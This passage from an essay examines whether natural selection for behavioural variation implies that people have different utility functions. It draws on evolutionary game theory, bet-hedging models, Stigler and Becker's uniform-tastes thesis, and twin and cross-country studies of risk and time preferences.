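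*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) raises a more basic objection, using a model in which births and deaths happen continuously instead of once per generation. Suppose a population grows at 10% a year in good times and shrinks at 2% a year in bad times, and spends half its time in each. Its long-run growth rate is the average of the two, 4%. Aggregate risk of this kind therefore does not reduce long-run growth, and a mixture of attitudes to risk brings no benefit.

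Robson and Robalino answer that this result depends on everyone having the same birth and death rates regardless of age. Robson and Samuelson later found that the difference between the two kinds of risk generally returns when fertility or mortality depends on age, although aggregate risk is not always the worse of the two. Since humans can't reproduce until well into their teens, the reply seems good, but it doesn't show how large the effect was among our ancestors.

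Robson and Robalino think experiments have to settle the matter, and they describe one by Oprea and Robalino. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. A subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, and people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. When a subject's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser, subjects took slightly less risk. The results were similar when subjects shared the laser but chose only for themselves, so reluctance to gamble on other people's behalf probably doesn't explain the difference. The experiment supports the idea that people dislike aggregate risk more than risk they face alone, but it doesn't test whether selection has made their attitudes to risk more varied.

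Selection can also remove most differences in attitudes to risk. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (Pulcu, 2017) simulated 15 strategies that combined different attitudes to risk with different ways of judging probabilities. They competed in 10,000 randomly changing environments for 100 generations each. Where competition was strongest, two strategies won about 98% of the runs. Both judged probabilities accurately, but one was indifferent to risk and the other sought it. Every risk-averse strategy died out. These results probably differ from Heller and Nehama's partly because Pulcu's strategies competed as separate types, so none could benefit from having members with different attitudes to risk.

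Population size also affects which mixture selection favours. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues found that growth was fastest when about 80% of offspring had the fast form, but extinction was least likely when almost none did. Large populations evolved towards 80%, while populations capped at 100 evolved a mixture with a lower risk of extinction. Human ancestors often lived in small groups, so selection may not have produced the mixture that maximises growth.

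### When it pays to be rare

In negative frequency-dependent selection, a trait does better the rarer it is. The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study how animals respond to sudden change. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove takes it only if nobody contests it. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. When two hawks fight, the winner gets V and the loser's payoff is −C, so each can expect (V − C)/2.

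If a share h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2.

Setting these equal gives h = V/C, if C is larger than V. With V = 1 and C = 2, half the population should be hawks.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are scarce, so they become more common. When hawks are too common, they mostly injure one another, and doves increase. Selection pulls the population back to the same mixture from either side.

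The stable mixture isn't good for the population. If everyone were a dove, the average payoff would be 0.5, twice what anyone gets in the mixture. Making the resource more valuable can lower payoffs further. Raising V from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of hawks to 75% and reduces everyone's average payoff from 0.25 to about 0.19. In Heller and Nehama's model, by contrast, the mixed population outgrows every uniform one. So we can't conclude that a difference benefits anyone just because selection maintains it.

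Chance can destroy the balance between hawks and doves in a finite population. In the simulations of *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* (2022), the share of hawks evolved to V/C, as predicted, unless V/C exceeded 0.9. Above that level, the few remaining doves died out by chance, and the hawks, which lost more from fights than they won, then went extinct.

The formula V/C also determines only how often animals fight overall. Trimmer and colleagues point out that the balance is the same whether half the animals always fight or each animal fights half the time, so a stable mixture of behaviour does not require animals to want different things.

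Hunt and Jaeggi think that negative frequency dependence may have shaped human personality, because people can gain by filling roles that few others in their group fill. They argue that selection is very unlikely to have maintained a type as a specialised role if most ancestral groups would have had no member of that type. They conclude that chronic, highly debilitating forms of autism and schizophrenia are too rare for this explanation, while attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder is common enough for it to be plausible. But many traits are that common without having been selected for, so being common enough is not sufficient evidence of selection.

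### How checking on partners keeps people different

*Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) gives a model closer to human social life. The first of two players decides whether to trust the second. Without trust, both get a payoff s. With trust, the second player can cooperate, which gives both a larger payoff r, or cheat, which gives the second player 1 and the first nothing. The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < r < 1.

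If the first player knows nothing about the second, the first player does best by refusing to trust, because a trusted partner does best by cheating. Both then get s. McNamara and colleagues then let first players check on their partners. Some first players always trust and some never do. Others give up a little of their payoff to look at a few of the partner's past decisions, and trust only if the partner cooperated in enough of them. Each second player inherits a probability of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1.

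When checkers saw only one past decision, second players always clustered around a single level of trustworthiness. When checkers saw two, some runs settled into a lasting mixture. First players included trusters, refusers and checkers, while second players fell into two groups, one that never cooperated and one that cooperated fairly often.

Second players form two groups because they meet some people who always trust and others who check first. Cheating every time is the best policy against someone who always trusts, but a checker will never trust a player who does this. If a checker requires two clean decisions out of two, someone who cooperates 90% of the time passes with probability 0.81 and can still profit from an occasional cheat, while someone who cooperates half the time passes with probability only 0.25. When both trusters and checkers are present, a middling level of honesty can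 therefore earn less than either complete dishonesty or fairly reliable cooperation.

Variation on each side then maintains variation on the other, since checking is worthwhile only if partners differ, and partners continue to differ because some people check and others don't. In some runs, the mixture cycled instead of settling. Trustworthy partners encouraged unconditional trust, which rewarded cheats. As cheats spread, refusal became more common until trustworthiness recovered.

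The model shows that social life can preserve differences without any change in the outside world, but it relies on a steady supply of new variation. In the stable two-group example, each level of trustworthiness mutated to each neighbouring level (one percentage point away) at a rate of 8% per generation. The inherited trait is a probability of cooperating, so the model does not establish whether cheats and cooperators want different things.

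### Selection that varies over place and time

Hawk–dove and the trust game belong to a wider set of cases. In *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) review how selection keeps two or more distinct forms within one population, mostly in animals. They distinguish five kinds of selection, any of which could maintain the forms by itself. The first three in the table depend on how common each form is.

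| Kind of selection | How it keeps several forms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rarity | Others overlook or prefer whatever is uncommon | Adders may be patterned or black, and crows probably take more of the commoner form |
| Deceptive mimicry | A disguise works only while mimics are few compared with the animals they imitate | Some female white-necked jacobin hummingbirds look like males, which spares them attacks at feeding sites |
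| Alternative tactics | Some individuals monopolise a resource and others find a way round them | Large male marine isopods guard females, while two other kinds of male slip past |
| Varying environments | Different forms do best in different places or periods | Some yellow monkey flowers are annual and others perennial, which suits them to dry or wet ground |
| Heterozygote advantage | Individuals with two different versions of a gene do best, so both versions persist | In a tortoise beetle with five colour forms, fewer eggs hatch when the parents have the same form |

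Falk and colleagues warn that a trade-off alone doesn't explain variation. If bold individuals find more food and cautious ones avoid more predators, the two advantages will almost never be exactly equal, and whichever type comes out slightly ahead should take over. Explaining why both types survive requires something more, such as predator numbers that vary from place to place, or a benefit from boldness that shrinks as more individuals become bold.

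Variation over place can maintain different types fairly easily, because each type can keep doing best somewhere. Variation over time does so less easily. When types breed true and the conditions behind the geometric-mean rule hold, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually dominates, however often other types do better in a single year. Hunt and Jaeggi note that biologists have long questioned whether changing conditions are enough to maintain variation, but think that fluctuating selection and negative frequency dependence can work together.

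Flexible behaviour also works against selection for differences in what people want. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one way of living produces 2 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while another does the reverse. A population that always lives one way grows by a long-run factor of √2 (about 1.41) per year. A half-and-half mixture averages 1.5 every year. But individuals who can tell which kind of year is coming and change their behaviour to match have 2 offspring every year.

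Robson and Robalino argue more generally that when a signal reveals the state of the environment, a type that responds to it will outgrow any type that doesn't. They cite female red squirrels in North America, which came to breed about 18 days earlier as a warmer climate made spruce cones more plentiful. Bet-hedging therefore has an advantage over flexibility only where individuals can't tell in time what kind of year is coming, or where finding out requires too many resources.

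## If selection favours variation, must utilities differ?

The models of bet-hedging, hawks and doves, and trust explain why members of a population behave differently. The second step of the four-step argument needs more than a difference in behaviour, because it is about what people want and enjoy. Two individuals can want the same things and still act differently, so the claim that utilities must differ is open to several objections.

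### Identical individuals can behave differently

Selection acts on utilities only through the behaviour they produce. In the hawk–dove game, all the animals can have the same utility function, the payoff itself. Identical animals that choose at random between hawk and dove before each meeting produce the same balance of behaviour as a mix of fixed hawks and fixed doves.

The two populations are not quite equivalent. In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) examined a series of models, from simple fluctuating selection to a hawk–dove game in a finite population, and found that selection acts on the two populations in subtly different ways. In a very small population, the average payoff can depend on whether behaviour varies between individuals or within each one. Suppose the resource is worth 1, an injury costs 2, and two of four animals are fixed hawks while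 the other two are fixed doves. A hawk can't meet itself, so only one of its three possible opponents is a hawk, and the average payoff across the four animals is 0.33. If each animal instead tosses a coin to choose between hawk and dove, fights are more common and the average is 0.25. In a population of 100, the gap is only about 0.0025.

Coin-tossing also fails to explain why the same individuals would be bold year after year. Wolf and colleagues (2013) explain variation between individuals separately from the consistency of each individual. But one cause of consistency they discuss is a lasting difference in individuals' states. A large animal might always fight because it usually wins, even if it values the food exactly as much as a small one does. Consistent differences in behaviour are therefore better evidence that utilities differ than a single choice is, but they aren't proof.

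The four-step argument is stronger when applied to attitudes to risk. In another of Heller and Nehama's examples, everyone chooses between 2 offspring for certain and a gamble with equal chances of giving everyone who takes it 5 or giving them all 1. The population grows fastest if two thirds take the gamble, which makes the average 4 offspring in a good generation and 4/3 in a bad one. Heller and Nehama accept that the population would do just as well if each person took the gamble with probability two thirds, but they object that no ordinary vNM utility function produces this behaviour.

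To see why, let u be the utility of the gamble and v the utility of the safe option. Someone who takes the gamble with probability q has an expected utility of

q·u + (1 − q)·v.

This number lies between u and v, so randomising can never be better than both options. The person should always gamble if u is larger and never gamble if v is larger. If u and v are equal, two thirds is no better than any other value of q. A small change in the payoffs also breaks the tie. If the safe option improves from 2 offspring to 2.1, the best share of gamblers falls only from 67% to 59%, but a vNM agent who was indifferent before will now play safe every time.

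A population with a range of attitudes to risk gets close to the best mixture while each member follows an ordinary utility function. This supports the view that utilities differ, but evolution could instead have produced people who randomise, whether or not their choices fit the theory. Heller and Nehama describe a version in which everyone has the whole range of attitudes and applies one at random to each decision. People would then be alike over a lifetime, even though they differ at any given moment. Uniform utility is also possible in the model, though slightly disadvantageous, since a population in which everyone has logarithmic utility loses only 2.1% of the best possible growth.

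### A shared function that depends on what other people do

People could also share a utility function that takes other people's choices as an input. If everyone in Heller and Nehama's example wanted as many offspring as possible relative to the population average, the better choice would depend on how many others were gambling.

| Share taking the gamble | Average offspring, good generation | Average offspring, bad generation | A gambler's expected offspring relative to the average | A cautious person's |
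|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 67% | 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.06 |

One more person would do better to gamble when only half the population gambles, but to play safe when 80% do. The only equilibrium is the mixture that maximises growth, in which two-thirds gamble and everybody has the same utility function.

This is a case of a general result that the mathematical biologist John McNamara published in 1995. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, restates it in terms of individuals who maximise something. Let r\*(s) be the average number of offspring that the established strategy leaves in environment s, and r(s) the average number that a rival strategy leaves. The established strategy is optimal if and only if the expected value of r(s)/r\*(s) is at most 1 for every possible rival.

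Long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the average number of offspring. If a small share ε of the population switches to the rival strategy, this logarithm changes from ln r\* to ln((1 − ε)·r\* + ε·r), which is approximately ln r\* + ε·(r/r\* − 1). Switching raises growth only if the expected value of r/r\* is above 1. So if individuals count their offspring relative to everybody else's, none can improve on the strategy with the highest geometric mean of offspring.

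Grafen explains that one offspring added to a population of ten is a tenth of the next generation, while a thousand added to a million is only a thousandth. In *Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, Frank (2011) likewise derives all measures of fitness from comparison with the population average, which makes each additional offspring worth less than the one before. In *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, Curry (2001) applies the same idea to economics, arguing that selection on risky choices can lead people to care about how they do compared with others.

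Heller and Nehama reply that such people would need to know what the whole population was doing, which they think is implausible for most of our evolutionary past. The table supports them, because someone who can't tell whether 50% or 80% are gambling can't tell which option is better. Our ancestors could watch their own band, but the average that matters in the model is taken over everyone exposed to the same risk. They also made the choice only once in a lifetime, so they couldn't learn by repeating it.

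Knowing what others are doing would not be quite enough either. If everyone notices that only half are gambling and responds at the same moment, all of them will gamble. When two thirds are gambling, everyone is indifferent, and the shared function doesn't determine who should take the risk. People would need to choose in turn, toss coins, or already differ slightly. McNamara's result allows for coin-tossing by assuming that whenever two behaviours can arise by mutation, so can every random mixture of them. Grafen calls this assumption untrue, though often reasonable to work with.

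It is also unclear whether evolution maximises anything in such cases. *Formal Darwinism: Some questions* argues that, when success depends on how common a trait is, selection typically doesn't maximise average fitness, and probably doesn't maximise anything closely related to it. The hawk–dove game supports the point about averages, since a population of doves would have twice the average payoff of the stable mixture. But each hawk and each dove in that mixture does as well as it can, given what the others do. A shared utility function requires only this, not that the population as a whole maximises anything.

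### Moving the differences into circumstances

Economists have a more general way to keep a single utility function. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They would have economists explain differences in behaviour by differences in people's incomes or the prices they face, including implicit prices that aren't charged in any market.

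Their best-known example is music. In it, people value musical appreciation, not the hours of listening themselves. They produce appreciation from time and from "consumption capital", a skill built up by earlier listening. A trained listener gets more appreciation from each hour.

Suppose two people each have 10 hours to divide between music and everything else, and both have the utility function √M + √Z, where M is appreciation and Z is the number of hours spent on other things. A beginner gets 1 unit of appreciation from an hour of music, and a trained listener gets 4. If someone who gets S units an hour spends t hours on music, their utility is

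√(S·t) + √(10 − t),

which is largest at t = 10·S/(1 + S). The beginner therefore spends 5 hours on music and the trained listener 8, although both have the same tastes.

Whether the beginner and the trained listener have the same utility function depends on how we describe the outcomes, as with Ann and Beth's cake. In terms of appreciation, both have the function √M + √Z. In terms of hours, the beginner has √t + √(10 − t) and the trained listener has 2·√t + √(10 − t), and changing the zero and the unit cannot turn one into the other.

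This method can be carried too far. Take any list of utility functions, one for each person, and write uᵢ(x) for the value that person i gives to outcome x. Now define

U(i, x) = uᵢ(x).

U is a single function that describes everyone correctly. If one friend values a cable-car ride at −5 and the other at 1, then U(first friend, ride) = −5 and U(second friend, ride) = 1. We can define such a function for any population, however varied its tastes, so we can't infer from U's existence whether people want the same things.

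Replacing the person's number with a description of their circumstances can turn U into an explanation, but only if we can identify those circumstances without looking at the choice we want to explain. Hours of past listening meet this condition, and they let us predict that the beginner will spend more time on music after similar training. If an economist instead infers a person's musical capital from how much music they choose, "capital" is only another label for the person and doesn't explain the choice.

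The circumstances must also change what people can get, rather than how they value it. The first friend's fear of heights is much of the reason the ride is bad for them, so listing it among their circumstances only renames a difference in utility. This is true even though a doctor could measure the fear by recording their heart rate on a balcony, and might predict quite accurately that they would refuse to ride. Similarly, Heller and Nehama use one formula, (y^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ), for almost everyone in their simple mixed population (at ρ = 1 they use ln y instead). But each person has their own value of ρ, which measures how much they dislike risk, so their utility functions differ even though they share a formula.

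Stigler and Becker present the uniformity of tastes as a hypothesis that can't be proved directly and must be justified by its usefulness. In their conclusion they call it "trivial" in one sense, since it only means applying economists' usual reasoning as widely as possible, but also a demanding challenge, because economists can no longer give up and attribute behaviour to tastes. They also say that they haven't dealt with attitudes to risk, the subject of Heller and Nehama's model, and that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

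*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014) tested part of Stigler and Becker's approach by randomly changing the opportunities open to participants and measuring their risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence. It found considerable differences in preferences between individuals at any one time. A follower of Stigler and Becker could attribute these to participants' different past experiences. That may be correct, but without evidence about those experiences, the explanation again amounts to assigning each person an unexplained number.

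### Whose growth does the mixture increase?

In Heller and Nehama's model, bet-hedging benefits a lineage whose members share one genotype but differ in their attitudes to risk, so those differences are not inherited. Geneticists call this kind of variation expressivity. If it explained all human differences in attitudes to risk, identical twins would be no more alike in those attitudes than strangers.

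This is an objection to treating the favoured differences as inherited types, but not to the claim that utilities differ, since someone whose caution arose by chance during development is just as cautious as someone who inherited it.

Grafen raises a more serious difficulty. He describes an asexual species in which each generation faces wet or dry conditions with equal probability. "Wet" offspring survive only in wet conditions and "dry" offspring only in dry ones, and a mother can divide her effort between the two kinds. Across the population, it is best to put half the effort into each. But selection does not favour any particular way of dividing that effort among mothers. Whether 100 mothers each produce two "wet" and two "dry" offspring, or 50 produce four "wet" offspring each and the other 50 produce four "dry" ones each, 200 offspring survive in either condition.

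The same selection pressure is compatible with 100 mothers who all want a balanced brood and with 100 mothers divided between two opposite preferences. The pressure towards different preferences is stronger in Heller and Nehama's model because each person either takes the risk or doesn't, so hedging is possible only across the population. People who can farm two fields, or split a season between fishing and hunting, can do some of the hedging themselves.

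Grafen also denies that bet-hedging describes anyone's decisions. The individuals with a given genotype jointly have the highest geometric mean growth, but this group "does not make decisions". Some biologists had thought that a mixed lineage sacrifices some of its members for the rest, an idea called coin-flipping altruism. In the example with 2 offspring or a gamble on 5 and 1, gamblers average 3 offspring and cautious people only 2, but relative to the population both do equally well at the two-thirds mixture. The lineage's growth rate is therefore not a utility function that its members share, and no member has to be trying to maximise it.

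### What sexual reproduction leaves room for

Sexual reproduction limits how different human minds can be. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explain why in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a mechanism for recognising cheats, depends on many genes working together. Because sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, children would rarely inherit the full set if only some people had the necessary genes.

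Suppose an adaptation needs 50 gene variants, and each child has an independent 90% chance of inheriting each one. The chance of inheriting all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Even at 99% for each variant, only about 60% of children would have the complete set. Such an adaptation can work reliably only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes it needs.

Different designs can still exist within a species if everyone carries the instructions for all of them and something selects which set to use. In humans, a gene on the Y chromosome selects between the male and female designs. In alligators the temperature of the eggs determines sex, and in ants diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides think that environmental cues usually work better than genetic switches for behaviour, because cues let an individual be peaceful or aggressive depending on whether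 aggression or passivity is punished where it lives.

Tooby and Cosmides therefore distinguish people's innate psychology, which they think is nearly universal, from the psychology people develop. They suggest, for example, that everyone of the same sex has the same mechanism for sexual jealousy, but that a man who is less attractive than his wife may become jealous more easily. Something like a shared utility function would then exist at the innate level, with circumstances as one of its inputs. But men in different circumstances would still want different things now, and anyone adding up utilities would have to count their present wants.

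The argument is more compatible with inherited differences of degree. A single gene can make a mechanism slightly more or less sensitive, and the effects of many such genes can add up without the genes having to work together. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to vary in this way in their tastes, activity levels and thresholds for anger. They also allow for adaptations that depend on one gene or a few, such as the ability to digest milk, and for variants that do better when rare.

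People who value the same things to different degrees have different utility functions. Suppose everyone values an evening by the quality of the food and the company, but Carol gives food a weight of 0.6 and company 0.4, while Dan gives food 0.4 and company 0.6.

| | Food | Company | Carol's utility | Dan's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Party | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

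Carol and Dan value the same two things and differ only in how much they value each, yet they rank the evenings in opposite orders. Attitudes to risk, measured by ρ, also differ by degree.

But if Dan merely felt everything twice as strongly, his vNM function would not change. People have different vNM functions only if they differ in relative weights or in the curve that links amounts to utilities.

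Tooby and Cosmides doubt that selection favoured most of these differences for their effects on the mind. Parasites evolve quickly and adapt to their hosts' most common proteins, so people with rare proteins are harder to infect. Selection therefore keeps human proteins varied, and some of this variation happens to affect the nervous system. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to houses built to the same plan in wood, brick and stone, where the termites that eat one house can't eat the next. If they are right, selection favours variation in proteins, and people's utilities differ as a side effect.

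### Fitness, preference and welfare

Fitness, preference and welfare need to be distinguished even when selection has directly favoured a difference in preferences. Fitness concerns how many descendants an individual can be expected to leave, a preference guides choice, and welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual.

Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that preferences evolved because they help an animal choose efficiently among actions with different advantages and drawbacks. An animal can do this by comparing food, water, rest and safety, without representing reproductive success. Tooby and Cosmides warn that promoting reproduction is a very different standard from happiness, health or well-being, although the standards often coincide in practice.

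People can also prefer things that don't increase their fitness. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, accepts that utility and fitness will often rank options similarly, because animals that want what helps them reproduce tend to leave more descendants. But in a species whose members learn from one another, a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces fitness. Some differences in what people want may therefore have little to do with natural selection.

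Schulz finds another difference between fitness and utility in how individuals come to fit their surroundings. Prairie dogs that face extreme temperatures can dig tunnels, which changes their surroundings and raises their fitness, and biologists see nothing suspect in this. A person who can't get what they want may stop wanting it, and their preferences are then better satisfied. Most economists and philosophers find this much more dubious. If someone in poverty has learned to want very little, it is unclear whether their life has gone better, even if their utility, measured by their own preferences, has risen.

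So an evolutionary explanation can't settle how much a difference matters morally. If sexual jealousy evolved because infidelity reduced our ancestors' reproductive success, that is no reason to give a jealous person's wishes extra weight. Nor does a difference matter less because it arose by accident. A child who finds cabbage unbearably bitter because of a chance variation in a protein dislikes it just as much as if selection had favoured that sensitivity, and the cook should take account of the dislike in both cases.

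### The inference that survives

Selection for variation does not by itself imply that utilities differ. A more defensible claim applies to populations in which selection maintains lasting differences in behaviour. Suppose that individuals can't find out in time which behaviour suits the conditions, that they can't hedge by dividing their own efforts, and that differences in strength, wealth or experience don't explain what they do. Suppose also that they choose by a stable way of valuing outcomes, without choosing at random or keeping track of what everyone else does. Different utility functions are then the most likely explanation for their behaviour. In a sexually reproducing species, the functions would probably differ mainly in the weights individuals give to the same kinds of things and in their attitudes to risk.

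## How much do people's preferences differ, and has selection kept the differences?

People differ considerably in risk tolerance, patience and generosity, even after allowing for measurement error. Researchers know much less about why these differences persist.

### Differences within and between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. To measure attitudes to risk, interviewers asked each person to choose between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. They raised the sure payment if the person chose the gamble and lowered it otherwise. After five choices, they knew roughly which sure payment the person valued as much as the gamble.

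As with the traveller's holidays, the answer gives one point on a person's vNM function. If €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 has a utility of 1, someone who values an even chance of €100 as much as €30 for certain gives €30 a utility of 0.5. Someone who values the same chance as much as €45 for certain gives €45 a utility of 0.5, so the two people have different functions.

Interviewers measured patience with similar choices between money today and more money in a year. For altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected €1,000 (or a local equivalent) people would donate. They also asked people to rate themselves. The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers had selected the questions that best predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

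Country averages differed by at least one standard deviation on every measure, but most of the variation was between people in the same country. Part of this within-country variation is measurement error, which makes people in the same country look more different than they are. If only half the measured variation were reliable, the share of variation between countries would double.

| | Variation between countries, as measured | If half the measured variation is reliable |
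|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 18% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 16% |

Trust is partly a belief about other people, so differences in trust need not be differences in utility.

Broad categories of people also predict individual preferences poorly. Women were more risk-averse than men in 95% of the countries, but the average gap was only about 0.17 standard deviations. If both sexes' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen woman is more risk-averse than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time.

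*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the comparison to 116 countries. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog post about the work, countries rank in much the same order across representative samples, so the differences between them are less likely to come from the wording of particular questions.

### Insurance and shared risk

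Heller and Nehama cite a 2001 study in which Halek and Eisenhauer estimated people's relative risk aversion from data on life insurance. About 80% of people fell between 0, which means indifference to risk, and 2, which means strong aversion. Heller and Nehama's model predicts this wide range.

The match with the insurance data supports the model less than it seems to. The model predicts different attitudes to aggregate (shared) risk and assumes that everyone is indifferent to risks they face alone, but life insurance mostly covers a risk that each household faces separately. Heller and Nehama think it plausible that people apply attitudes that evolved for gambles over offspring to gambles over money. For the insurance data to support the model, people would also have to treat risks they face alone the way they treat shared risks.

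Oprea and Robalino's experiment with stacked boxes and a laser compares the two kinds of risk directly. In one version, the subject's stack hung from the ceiling while the others stood on the floor, so a shot that hit the other stacks tended to miss the subject's. Subjects then took slightly more risk than when they played alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Robson and Robalino report that sharing the laser when all the stacks stood on the floor reduced risk-taking by about as much as the typical gap between men and women.

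These results are averages. To test Heller and Nehama's prediction, researchers would need to find out whether individuals differ in how strongly they react to sharing the laser.

### How much of the difference is noise?

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people who had answered more than once. On average, an estimated 61% of the variation between people was reliable (not due to random error) when they rated their own willingness to take risks, but only 25% was reliable in behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

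The measures also agreed poorly with one another. Someone who avoids risky investments may drive fast or smoke, so a single number for "attitude to risk" leaves out much of what a person wants. Even a stable measure can be misleading. Smoking had a reliability of 91% over time, but addiction could produce that consistency without any lasting taste for danger.

Some apparent differences in attitudes to risk may be differences in how people handle complicated questions. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) had subjects value lotteries and also risk-free payments split into parts to resemble lotteries. Subjects made many of the same odd choices in both tasks, and those who made them in one tended to make them in the other.

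So lottery choices alone are weak evidence that people have different utility functions. The more reliable self-ratings make it hard to dismiss all the variation as noise, though they don't determine anyone's utility function precisely.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a particular population that comes from genetic differences. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to patience and differences in experience contribute 6. Heritability is then 4/10, or 40%. If more equal schooling halved the variance from experience, heritability would rise to 4/7, or 57%, even though nobody's genes had changed.

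A heritability of 40% therefore does not mean that genes produce 40% of any one person's patience, or that people cannot become more patient. It also does not explain why one population is more patient than another.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. They assume both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings. Suppose the correlation in risk aversion is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The gap of 0.20 represents half the genetic effect, so heritability is twice that, or 40%. The remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation comes from their shared upbringing. The other 55% of the variation comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

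Measurement error can make a large genetic effect look small. If a task is only 25% reliable, a true heritability of 40% will look like 10%. *The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo, 2023) therefore estimated the error separately in an experiment that paid adult twins for their choices.

| Trait | Evidence | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Earlier twin studies combined | 25% |
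| Risk aversion | Kettlewell and colleagues' most general models | 36–48% |
| Willingness to take risks | Genomic study, one yes-or-no question | 5% |
| Risky behaviour | Same genomic study, several questions combined | 16% |
| Patience | Earlier twin studies combined | 38% |
| Patience | Kettlewell and colleagues' preferred model | No genetic effect found |

Single studies vary even more. The twin experiment in *Heritability of attitude toward economic risk* put heritability at 57%. Results also depend on the model, and some of the simpler models Kettlewell and colleagues tried showed almost no genetic influence on risk aversion. The published version of their study, *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making*, still concludes that genes matter more for attitudes to risk than earlier work suggested.

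In the preferred model, the family environment accounts for 33% of the variation in patience. When the researchers ignored risk aversion, genes accounted for that share instead. A choice between money now and more money later depends partly on how much extra utility the larger sum brings, which also determines how averse people are to risk. Earlier studies may therefore have mistaken inherited risk aversion for inherited impatience.

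The genomic study covered more than 900,000 people and found 99 places in the genome linked to willingness to take risks. Its estimates are probably too low, because such studies mostly miss rare genetic variants and a single question is a crude measure of that willingness.

Heritability estimates for personality in Western samples usually lie between 30% and 70%. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, by Stewart-Williams, describes a review of 2,748 publications in which every trait was partly heritable. Well-being is probably partly heritable too, but inherited differences in well-being are not evidence of different tastes. If one person is always 2 points happier than another, whatever happens to them both, their utility functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same preferences.

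Bet-hedging could explain at most about half of the variation in Kettlewell and colleagues' twin study. The differences in Heller and Nehama's model don't come from genes, so they could account only for variation that identical twins don't share. Ordinary differences in experience also contribute to that variation.

### Personality and family size among the Aché

Evolutionary psychologists have explained what people share better than why they differ, as Marsh and Boag (2013) point out in *Evolutionary and differential psychology*. One way to look for selection is to check whether people with a certain trait have more children. Contraception can obscure the answer, so a population that rarely uses it is more informative.

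In *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, Bailey, Walker and colleagues (2013) studied such a population, the Aché of eastern Paraguay, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. The researchers asked 110 people to rate themselves on a standard personality questionnaire, but the answers did not fit the five traits that psychologists usually find in Western samples. The anthropologist Kim Hill, who had worked with the Aché for over 30 years, then rated 66 men.

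Hill's ratings of extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism were unrelated to the men's own, so the researchers used only Hill's. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately well for conscientiousness and openness, and the researchers combined them. They estimated heritability from a family tree of 2,132 people and compared each participant's number of children with the number expected at that age.

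| Trait | Heritability (standard error) | Relation to number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (men only) | 79% (28) | 0.57 more children per standard deviation, borderline |
| Agreeableness (men only) | 66% (31) | None found |
| Neuroticism (men only) | 57% (36) | None found |
| Conscientiousness | 26% (17) | Slightly fewer at both extremes, borderline |
| Openness | 9% (15) | None found |

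The heritability estimates are very imprecise. For extraversion, the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from 23% to over 100%. The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of genes and shared upbringing, and Hill's knowledge of the families may have influenced the ratings.

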